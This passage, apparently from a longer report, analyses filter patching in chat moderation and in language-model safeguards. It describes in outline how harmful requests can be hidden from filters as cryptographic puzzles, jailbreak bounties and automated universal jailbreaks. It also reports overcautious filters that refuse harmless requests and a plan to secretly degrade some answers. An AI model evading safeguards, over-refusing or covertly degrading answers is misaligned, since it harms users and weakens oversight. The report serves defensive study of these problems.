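where *n* is the product of two secret primes. Cryptographers assume that anyone who doesn't know the primes has to do the squarings one after another. The person who made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut.

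For example, let *n* be 7 × 11 = 77, *r* be 2 and *t* be 10. A solver who doesn't know the primes starts with 2 and squares ten times, keeping the remainder after dividing by 77 each time, and gets 16. The maker multiplies 7 − 1 by 11 − 1 to get 60, finds that 2^10 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and only has to calculate 2^4 = 16. Anyone can find the primes when the numbers are this small, but with very large primes and a *t* in the billions, the solver has to do vastly more work than the maker.

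The attacker encrypts a harmful request with the solution to a puzzle, then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in the apparently random word choices of an innocent prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle and carry out the request, but the filter does not, so it cannot tell the prompt from any other.

The model in this proof is contrived, because Ball and colleagues designed it to look for hidden puzzles and obey them. The theorem therefore shows that a fast filter can't protect every possible model but leaves open whether one could protect a particular model in use today. A filter as powerful as the model could solve the puzzle too, although Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then use the unprotected model. If the model shares a secret key with the attacker, even a filter with much more computing power than the model can't recognise the harmful prompts.

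They prove a similar result for filters that check answers. A model can produce harmful answers that no efficient filter can tell from safe ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The proof uses a specially constructed definition of harm, which neither the model nor the filter can consult while running. The result is most relevant to answers whose consequences are hard to foresee, such as a complicated business plan, and least to a plainly worded insult.

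Where these assumptions hold, patching can never reach a stable rule set. The proofs don't set a minimum for how often people would exploit the remaining holes, so an operator could still achieve a very low failure rate against ordinary users.

Neither proof covers defences inside the model, and one such defence needed no past evasions. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) adjusts selected attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine which earlier words affect the next one. After training on plainly worded harmful requests and harmless ones, without any jailbreaks, it rejected an average of 96.4% of attacks. Adding two families of jailbreak to the training raised this only to 96.6%. Both versions refused about 10% of the harmless requests in a test for excessive caution. If the result holds against people who adapt to the defence, developers could stop many new jailbreaks before anyone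 reports them.

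## What does patching cost ordinary users, and what else have platforms tried?

Almost every patch blocks some harmless messages along with the evasion it targets. One patch may block very few, but operators keep adding patches for years and have little reason to remove any, so the wrongful blocks add up. Some platforms have therefore tried changing who can talk to whom, or what happens after a block, instead of banning more words.

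### How false positives accumulate

Suppose the moderator of the marb forum has 200 rules, and each wrongly blocks 1 harmless message in 10,000. If the rules make their mistakes independently, a harmless message gets past all of them with probability

(1 − 1/10,000)^200 ≈ 0.98

so together they block about 2% of harmless messages. A member who posts 50 harmless messages a day has a 63% chance of losing at least one of them.

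The total is lower if the rules overlap, since 50 patterns that all catch "marble" block little more than one does. But the mistakes may fall mostly on a few people. If stonemasons make up a tenth of the membership, post as often as everyone else and write all the wrongly blocked messages, the filter blocks about 20% of their posts, even though the forum's average is 2%.

Later patches tend to block more harmless messages for each banned one they stop. The moderator usually hears about the most popular evasions first, so her later patches stop rarer ones, but each may block just as many harmless messages. Suppose members post 10,000 harmless messages a day and each rule wrongly blocks one of them. Her first patch stops an evasion that people used 50 times a day, but her 200th stops one that people used once a month, so it blocks about 30 harmless messages for each banned one. If people stop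 trying that evasion, the rule still blocks a harmless message every day.

The moderator could delete the old rule, but then the evasion might return, as some spam tricks may have done after SpamAssassin's developers retired old rules. As a compromise, she could have the rule record matches without blocking them, and let it block again if banned messages began to appear among them.

An operator can also replace the whole filter. thatgamecompany, which makes the online game *Sky: Children of the Light*, announced an overhaul of its chat filters in March 2024, based on players' feedback and its own audits. It says the new filters wrongly block fewer messages but gives no figures. The company also stops players from sharing official friend invitation links inside the game, partly because people had used such links to scam and abuse players. Players have to send real invitations outside the game.

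### Why complaints don't correct the balance

People whose harmless messages get blocked often gain little by complaining. A player who wants to warn a teammate about a monster can reword the warning in seconds, while an answer to an appeal would come too late to help. Some people leave, and the operator may never learn why.

Suppose members of the marb forum report one in five of the banned messages that get through, but only one in 100 of the harmless messages that the filter blocks. On a day with 10 missed messages and 200 wrongful blocks, the moderator receives two complaints of each kind. Her filter looks balanced, but it blocks 20 harmless messages for every banned message it misses, and patching until the complaints match would preserve that ratio.

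Delay makes this worse. A report of abuse may arrive within minutes and point to a particular message, but complaints about a bad patch may keep arriving for weeks. By then the moderator may have added ten more rules and be unable to tell which rule is responsible. To find out, she could read a random sample of the messages each rule has recently blocked.

### Where to draw the line when users adjust to it

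*Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2025) uses a mathematical model to study how strict a filter should be when users know the rule and adjust their posts to it. In the model, a harmful trend such as election misinformation tempts people to exaggerate, because posts that follow the trend get more attention.

In a simple version with one scale, let *x* be the score of what a user really thinks and *z* the score of what they post, with higher scores closer to the trend. If the filter allows the post, the user's benefit is

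*z* − *c*(*z* − *x*)²

where *c* measures how much they dislike misrepresenting themselves. If the filter blocks the post, they lose the first term. Without a filter, the best choice is *z* = *x* + 1/(2*c*). When *c* is 0.25, everyone exaggerates by two points.

Suppose the filter blocks every post that scores above 4. A user whose own view scores 1 still posts at 3. A user at 3 would like to post at 5 but stops at 4, so the filter makes the post more honest. A user at 5 tones the post down to 4. A user at 9 would have to change too much to get past the filter, so they post what they think and the filter blocks it.

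Ahmadi and colleagues measure distortion as the squared distance between *x* and *z*, counting only users whose own view the filter would allow. In this model, adding a filter can reduce a user's distortion but never increase it. They also count it as a restriction on free speech whenever the filter would block the version a user most wants to post.

To see how these two measures conflict, imagine 100 users whose own views score from 1 to 5, with 10 users at 1, 20 at 2, 40 at 3, 20 at 4 and 10 at 5.

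| The filter blocks scores above | Reduction in total distortion | Users who can't post their preferred version |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27.5% | 100 |
| 3 | 55% | 90 |
| 4 | 50% | 70 |
| 5 | 25% | 30 |
| 6 | 7.5% | 10 |
| 7 | 0% | 0 |

Tightening the limit from 3 to 2 makes both results worse, because it puts many users' own views over the limit. Loosening it from 3 to 4 gives up little of the benefit and lets 20 more users post what they want. An operator willing to restrict at most 30 users would choose a limit of 5.

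Ahmadi and colleagues conclude that the operator should set the limit where many posts will end up close to it. A moderator who patches in response to complaints might instead see a cluster of posts just inside the limit, mistake them for near misses and tighten the rule, even though in their model the cluster is a sign that the rule is working.

Real posts have many features instead of one score. Ahmadi and colleagues proved that finding the best filter is then NP-hard, even if the filter only adds up weighted features, so no known method finds it quickly in every case. They developed an approximate method, tested it on artificial data, typically 500 posts with five features each, and found the same trade-off. They did not test whether real users respond this way.

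The model also leaves out disguise. In the model, users can lower a post's score only by changing what it expresses, but a real marb seller can swap a letter for a digit, which lowers the score without changing the offer. The results therefore apply better to rules about degree, such as how misleading a post may be, than to a ban on selling something.

### Steering harm towards a target

*Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues, 2026) applies the principle of a thermostat to a platform. Its moderator repeatedly measures how harmful the posts are, how much people post and how much engagement the posts receive, then chooses actions that should bring all three closer to their targets. It doesn't try to remove every harmful post, so it aims for a steady level of failures rather than a stable rule set.

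They tested this in a simulation of 10,000 users over 100 time steps, repeated ten times. Each post had a harmfulness score between 0 and 1, and the target was an average of 0.3. The targets for activity and engagement were their levels without moderation. For each measure, the loss was

((actual value − target) ÷ target)²

so a 10% shortfall in activity added 0.01 to the loss and a 50% shortfall added 0.25. The total also included a penalty for using an action too severe or too mild for the post.

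The moderator could do nothing, warn the user, demote the post, remove it or ban the user. Tessa and colleagues based the effects of these actions on earlier studies of real platforms. On average, a warning made a user's later posts 10% less harmful. A removal made them 20% less harmful but also reduced the user's activity by 20%. A demotion cut the post's contribution to all three measures by 75% but did not change the user's later behaviour.

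They compared two controllers against simpler strategies. The predictive controller estimated the effects of each action up to 50 steps ahead. The PID controller, a standard engineering design, responded to the current distance from the targets, the distance accumulated over time and the latest change in that distance.

| Strategy | Total loss in ordinary conditions | Total loss with a surge of harm |
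|---|---|---|
| No moderation | 0.621 | 1.565 |
| Remove posts scoring above 0.7 | 0.677 | 1.298 |
| Remove posts, adjusting the threshold to the level of harm | 0.625 | 1.310 |
| Choose the action by the post's severity | 0.315 | 1.241 |
| Predictive controller | 0.080 | 0.912 |
| PID controller | 0.065 | 0.661 |

In ordinary conditions, removing every post above a fixed score was slightly worse than doing nothing, because it met the target for harm but reduced activity and engagement. With the PID controller, harm stayed slightly off target, but the loss from reduced activity was 0.025, compared with 0.340 under the fixed cutoff.

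In the surge scenario, users temporarily became more likely to write harmful posts, as they might during a bitter election. Most strategies suppressed the harm, but activity and engagement largely failed to recover afterwards. Both recovered much better under the PID controller. The strategy that matched actions to severity used bans increasingly often, while the controllers mostly used removals. The controllers also took about twice as many actions as the simpler strategies, and the loss did not account for the resources needed to carry them out.

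The comparison favours the controllers, because they were designed to reduce the same kinds of loss that Tessa and colleagues used to judge every strategy. They were also given the probability of each action having each effect. The failure to recover is partly due to the simulation's design, which made the effects of removals and bans permanent and added no new users. On a real platform, people may calm down, return or bring their friends.

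The simulated users also never disguised a post to lower its score. On the marb forum, the filter's measure of harm would miss any message that got past the filter. When members found a new evasion, measured harm would fall and the controller would loosen moderation while actual marb trading was rising. An operator would need a measure of harm that evaders can't influence so easily, such as people's judgments of a random sample of posts.

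### Help pages and rephrased messages

A help page like the one Tumblr shows on searches about eating disorders may interrupt someone who is curious or struggling, while everyone else can scroll past it to the results. Showing it on the wrong search therefore does users little harm. If TikTok had put a help page on the recovery hashtag it blocked by mistake, people could have reached the results with one extra step instead of finding none.

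The studies of banned hashtags measured what people posted, so they don't show how many people sought help after seeing a help page. Warning labels, a related measure, can attract attention. One study that Tessa and colleagues cite found that labelled posts received more engagement than unlabelled ones, although the labelled posts may have come from more popular accounts. Users can avoid a help page by misspelling the search term, and they never see it if the platform recommends the posts to them directly.

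Since March 2026, Roblox has used an AI system to replace some profanity with milder wording. In the company's example, "Hurry tf up!" becomes "Hurry up!". The original message still counts as a violation, and players who keep swearing face the same penalties as before. Roblox hopes eventually to stop using the hash signs completely.

Rephrasing can make false positives less harmful even if they remain just as common, because the teammate still learns that he should hurry. It may also remove a reason to evade the filter, since a player who only wants to get a message across no longer has to try another spelling, although someone who wants to insult a teammate still does.

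But Roblox has not published measurements of rephrasing's effect. Some messages also have no harmless version, such as a request for a child's phone number. A bad rephrasing can be more misleading than a mask, because other players may see a sentence the sender never meant.

The notice that the text has changed helps evaders just as a mask does, because they can keep trying until no notice appears. A group that knows which insult gets replaced by a certain polite phrase could also use that phrase to convey the insult, much as players in Toontown used SpeedChat's stock sentences to pass secret codes.

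### Penalties that follow the user

A filter that only blocks messages lets people try as often as they like. If blocked messages also carry a penalty, people risk something with each attempt. Suppose every new wording has a one-in-five chance of getting past the marb filter. With unlimited attempts, a seller will almost certainly succeed. If the forum suspends his account after five blocks, his chance of getting a message through before that is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%.

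False positives could then get harmless members suspended. Under the 200 rules, a member who posts 50 harmless messages a day gets about one block a day, so the forum would suspend her after about five days. The moderator could reduce this problem by resetting the count daily. She would reach five blocks on only about one day in 300, while a seller who tried one spelling after another would face the same limit as before.

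Bans have had mixed results on real platforms. In the studies that Tessa and colleagues review, many people leave or become less toxic after a platform bans accounts or communities, but smaller groups may become more toxic for a time. Bans on Reddit forums can also move the behaviour elsewhere. The marb seller could open a new account or switch to a code the filter has never blocked. Penalties therefore work best when accounts are hard to replace.

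### Age checks and limits on who may chat

Age checks limit who can talk to whom, whatever words they use. Since January 2026, everyone who wants to chat on Roblox has had to let software estimate their age from their face. Roblox told Ofcom that, by default, players aged 9 to 12 can chat in games only with under-16s and trusted friends. Those aged 13 to 15 can chat with people aged 9 to 17, and adults with people aged 16 or over. A coded message from an unknown adult should therefore never reach a 12-year-old, even if no filter recognises the code.

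Roblox's *A New Era of Safety* (2026) reports that the age estimates for under-18s were off by an average of 1.4 years in a laboratory's tests. This is a large error for age groups that span only three or four years. A 12-year-old whom the software estimates to be 13 can chat with 17-year-olds. Players can appeal by showing identification or asking a parent to correct their age.

The checks also took chat away from many people. About a month after Roblox began requiring them in Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands, more than half of daily users there had completed one. That left up to half without chat, although some of them may not have wanted it.

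People soon began selling accounts that had already passed the age checks. WIRED found accounts verified as belonging to children as young as nine on eBay for as little as $4, according to FlowingData's *Age verification on Roblox using AI is not good* (2026). An adult using one could chat with children as if he were a child. eBay said it was removing the listings, as MediaPost's *Roblox Age-Verification Faces Widespread Criticism* reports. Roblox also acknowledged to Ofcom that people can use someone else's account or share a device with a sibling. It looks for players whose behaviour doesn't fit their recorded age and may ask them to repeat the check.

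Adults could also reach children outside the chat. In tests in 2026, eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, found that adults could send young children connection requests without a parent's consent. Adults and children could reply to each other's posts on forums outside the games. In August, Roblox agreed to require parental consent before adults can contact children they don't know, and to pay for an independent audit of its safety measures. It had three months to make the changes. A spokesperson told Reuters that the company had kept its earlier commitments, according to The Straits Times' *Australia secures court-enforceable child safety undertaking from Roblox* (2026).

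Nobody has yet published evidence of how much the age checks reduced grooming or other harm. When Roblox replied to Ofcom, it was still assessing the checks' overall effect. The independent audit could provide some of this evidence if it counts how often adults still reach children through any channel, not just how many people have passed a check.

Roblox has since restricted communication further. In June it introduced separate account types for different ages worldwide, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Roblox launches 3 age-based account tiers worldwide* (2026). Accounts for children aged 5 to 8 have all communication switched off by default. Roblox has also disabled chat for everyone in the United Arab Emirates, according to Al Shouk's *Roblox still lacks effective tools to moderate Arabic chat* (2026). That prevents every evasion of the chat filter there, but it also blocks every harmless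 message, and players who still want to talk can move to an app that Roblox doesn't moderate.

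## What does this imply for the safeguards of language models?

When someone gets past a language model's safeguards, the developer finds out and blocks that route in the next version, much as operators patch a chat filter. But a player's disguised message has to make sense to another player, who may be a child, whereas a disguised request to a chatbot can use any language or code the model can process, which is far more than any player knows. Williams-King and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the fact that users can write whatever they like and the model may treat any text it receives as an instruction.

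Disguising a message still has drawbacks: fewer people can read it in a game, and a chatbot may answer it less ably. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions without a jailbreak, 49% under one jailbreak and 32.3% under another. Guessing would have scored about 25%, so the second jailbreak left the model barely usable for hard science. A safeguard can therefore do some good even against people who get past it. But the difference between the two jailbreaks suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

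### Nobody complains about a successful jailbreak

An insulted player can report the insult, but someone who gets forbidden help from a chatbot has little reason to report it, and nobody else is in the conversation. Victims sometimes complain, as people did when they recognised themselves in Grok's images. But the victim of a cyberattack usually can't tell whether the attacker used a chatbot to write the code.

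A jailbreak can therefore keep working for as long as its users don't disclose it. If a developer takes six months to notice a jailbreak and a day to patch it, patching it in an hour would hardly reduce the time it works. Developers need other ways to find their failures, though each of these misses some.

Developers can monitor conversations afterwards, using slower and more careful checks than a live filter allows. In June 2026 Anthropic began to require 30-day storage of all traffic on its most capable models, partly to detect new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests. This could reveal a forbidden task that a user had split into harmless parts, but probably not if the user spread them over several accounts or months. A monitor can also miss the same attacks as the filter. Peng and colleagues assumed in their experiments that the developer could recognise a harmful answer after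 sending it. That is harder in biology, where sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

Bug bounties pay outsiders to report jailbreaks. Peng and colleagues expect early reports to help most if most people who find jailbreaks mean well and use the same strategies as malicious users. A developer can't easily check this, because malicious users don't send in reports. Bounties can also miss jailbreaks that better-equipped people would find. Participants in one Anthropic bounty made 569,000 attempts on a set of classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of forbidden questions. Experts outside the bounty then found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

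Outside testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, have more of this expertise but may have little time with each model. Before Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5, bounty participants spent over 1,000 hours on it and found no universal jailbreak, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Testers also examine the safeguards in place at the time, and a later update could introduce a new vulnerability.

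Public claims of a successful jailbreak partly serve the same purpose as user complaints, which is to reveal evasions. In June 2026 a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic concluded that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already publicly available. Anthropic also reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had obtained genuinely dangerous material. The company had to judge whether its own product had failed, whereas in a game the player who receives an insult can say whether it was harmful.

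### Profanity and biological weapons

Peng and colleagues, whose patches worked well after a single example, don't claim that patching is always enough. For it to be enough, the developer has to find a jailbreak before malicious users can exploit it, then fix it quickly with a method that also stops variants. Each failure must also do little enough harm that the developer can patch it before the harm adds up.

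A chatbot that sometimes swears meets these conditions. People who trick it into swearing often post the result, so the developer soon hears about it. Even a few thousand more swear words before the fix do little damage. Help with a biological weapon could fail all of these conditions. Few people ask for it, they have good reason to keep quiet, and the developer can't take back an answer someone has already read.

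Suppose the safeguards fail on one attempt in 1,000 in both cases. If people make a million attempts a year to get the chatbot to swear, it swears 1,000 times, and the developer has plenty of examples to learn from. If people make 1,000 attempts a year to get help with a biological weapon, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds within the year is

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

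To bring this chance down to 1%, the developer would have to cut the failure rate to about one in 100,000. If failures decline as slowly as they do in debugging, a hundredfold reduction takes about 100 times as much testing. Ordinary users' attempts can provide that testing for profanity, but for weapons, testers have to make nearly all the attempts themselves, preferably before the release.

Real attempts aren't independent, because someone with a universal jailbreak can use it for one question after another. But a single answer doesn't give an attacker a weapon, and Peng and colleagues ask whether serious damage would take only a few exchanges or a long series, which would give the developer more time to notice. They also suggest that people may try a jailbreak on minor requests, such as repeating a swear word, before using it for anything dangerous. Patches against trivial misuse would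 then also partly protect against serious misuse, but only if serious attackers rely on jailbreaks that other people have already tried.

How much harm a failure does also depends on what people can get elsewhere. In 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities, running from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). The score depends on four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have;
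- how many different tasks it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack;
- how easily an attacker can learn the technique.

If a jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, it scores 0 whatever its other qualities. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw before anyone else could find it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score 0 now, even though the safeguard fails in the same way, because every scanner detects Log4Shell and the attacker gains nothing new.

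### Models that nobody can recall

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. The developer can later publish a safer version, but can't make anyone switch to it. Users can also remove any separate filters and train the model further until it stops refusing. The developer can't monitor these users' conversations or cut off their access.

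A developer can't patch copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so the safeguards in those copies stay as they were on the day of release while people keep learning how to get past them. Suppose people find two new jailbreaks a month. If a developer runs its own model and patches each jailbreak after a month, an average of two will work at any time. On a downloaded copy, 24 will work after a year and 48 after two.

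The developer therefore has to build any lasting protection into the weights beforehand. One approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so the model has less to reveal. In October 2026, AISI reported that this was effective and selective for open-weight protein models, but that the protection might not survive further training. A user with suitable data might be able to add the missing knowledge.

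Open-weight models also limit how long a closed model's safeguards remain useful. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) put open models four to eight months behind closed ones. In July 2026, AISI found that recent open models were four to seven months behind on hacking tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. If that gap holds, a hacking ability that first appears in a closed model in January will be available in an open one by August at the latest. A jailbreak of the closed model would then score lower on Anthropic's scale only because attackers could use the open model instead.

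### Layers of classifiers

Developers of a closed model can add filters around it and keep changing them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced the system that Anthropic has been developing since. Researchers write a "constitution" that defines harmful and acceptable content, then use it to generate training examples. When a new kind of threat appears, they can revise the constitution and generate new examples without first collecting real evasions. The original system had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer.

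Further testing revealed jailbreaks in which the prompt and the answer could each look harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore used a single classifier that judges the answer together with the prompt, much as Kaushik and Hasan recommended checking whole conversations on Roblox. This classifier cost 50% more to run, so they added a cheaper first stage that passes only suspicious exchanges to it.

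In the newest version, the first stage is a probe, a simple calculation based on the model's internal activity as it writes. The proofs that no outside filter can be perfect don't cover such a probe, because it uses information from inside the model. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of exchanges for refusal.

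Anthropic paid testers to attack each version with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. It counted as universal if it did so for all eight.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks found by these testers | Running cost (first system = 100) | Real requests refused |
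|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Testers estimated that the four universal jailbreaks in the first system took them an average of 27 hours each. The one in the second system took 100 hours. In about 1,736 hours of testing, the newest system showed only one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find.

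The newest system has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but the numbers are small. At the first system's rate, testers would have found about four in 198,000 attempts, with roughly a 12% chance of finding at most one. The three later systems together are better evidence of improvement, because testers found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the first system's rate. Anthropic also changed the questions and payments during this period, so the rounds are not strictly comparable. The fall in running costs is much clearer, and it matters for patching because a developer is more likely to keep a safeguard on if it is cheap to run.

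### Fable 5's first two months

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations because of its hacking abilities. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, they pass it to a less capable model, originally Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic tells the user when this happens. At launch, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

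A false positive then gives the user a weaker answer instead of a refusal, which let Anthropic make the filter very strict without making the product useless. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that, the day after the launch, the question "What is protein?" was enough to bring in the weaker model.

Anthropic had also planned to secretly reduce the quality of some answers when users seemed to be developing advanced language models. It gave up the secrecy within two days after protests from researchers, and now tells those users that a weaker model is answering. Evaders can learn from this notice that an attempt has failed, as they can from the hash signs on Roblox.

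The first major patch came with serious disruption. Researchers at Amazon got past the safeguards and had Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produce code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of this and imposed export controls on both models on 12 June, three days after their release. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationalities right away, so it suspended access for everyone.

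According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. Access returned on 1 July. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Its success rate against that technique is weak evidence of how well it would block variations that people might try next.

Anthropic says the failure was minor, since several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. The government still treated it as urgent. The two sides had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak, which is one reason Anthropic gives for proposing its scale. Anthropic also set up a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks, and said it was creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

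In biology, Anthropic has instead been patching its filter to allow more questions. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because misuse could be catastrophic, then looked for questions it could safely allow. By August it had rewritten the classifier's constitution with expert advice and retrained the classifier, which cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

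A developer that starts with a strict filter will hear about most of its mistakes through complaints. Biologists who pay for a model and see a notice every time it withholds an answer have more reason to complain than a player who can reword a masked message in seconds. A developer that starts with a lenient filter may not hear about most of its mistakes, because successful jailbreakers have no reason to complain. However, starting strict leaves harmless users, including some medical researchers, without the model's full abilities for weeks or months.

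In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called for legal requirements. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation that would cover risk assessments, testing and audits, and the pace of frontier AI development. He argues that developers can make the risks of AI very small, though never exactly zero. The expected harm from jailbreaks is roughly

number of attempts × failure rate × harm per failure

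If a new model doubles the harm each failure can do, the developer has to halve the failure rate to keep the expected harm the same. A steady failure rate that was acceptable for one model may therefore be unacceptable for its successor, even if the filter works as well as before.

### Will jailbreaks stay expensive?

AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, but some now take much longer to find. Between two models released six months apart, the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold, which UKTN (2025) describes as an increase from minutes to several hours. AISI also found that protection varied between models and improved only for certain kinds of request, so this increase is not a general trend.

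This could be progress even if no safeguard is ever perfect. Anthropic's stated goal for Fable 5 is to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. A long search discourages people with only a casual interest, and it leaves evidence. In Anthropic's bounties, testers made about 53,000 attempts for each high-risk vulnerability they found in the first system, and 198,000 for the only one they found in the newest. A customer who made a small fraction of those attempts on a live service would probably set off the classifiers many times, and the developer could close the account.

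Williams-King and colleagues are more pessimistic, because jailbreaks take so much less effort to develop than defences. Automation could reduce that effort further. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If 100 copies of a program could split a search that takes an expert 30 hours, and each worked as fast as the expert, they would finish in 18 minutes. Only one person has to run the search, because everyone else can copy the result, as visitors to JailbreakChat did in 2023.

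Automation can replace hours of expert work, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the number of attempts. A program still has to send its prompts to the developer's service, where it risks detection and the loss of its account. The 40-fold increase that AISI measured is in expert time, so automated attackers could undo much of it. An increase in the number of attempts needed should last longer, as long as attackers can't easily open new accounts. However, they could do much of the work on an open-weight model that nobody monitors, because disguises that get past one model often get past another, as Jian and colleagues found.

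Developers can automate their testing too, which lets them find some holes before attackers do. Anthropic tested Fable 5 with a program that had 400 turns to complete a short hacking task and could go back and try again whenever a classifier blocked it. The company reported that Fable 5 was more resistant than its earlier public models, and at launch it had not seen a successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic tasks.

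Williams-King and colleagues think the way to end the cycle of patching is to design systems in which whole classes of attack are impossible. They compare jailbreaks to memory errors, which let an attacker overwrite parts of a running program. These errors still account for about 70% of reported software vulnerabilities after decades of attempts to defend against them, but some newer programming languages rule them out almost completely. Where a failure would be catastrophic, Williams-King and colleagues recommend formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a system meets its specification or to put an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

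Even very careful engineering leaves some errors. Williams-King and colleagues cite NASA, which spends about $30 million a year to keep a 400,000-line program to 0.01 bugs per 1,000 lines, or about four bugs in total. Ordinary professional software has 15 to 50 bugs per 1,000 lines.
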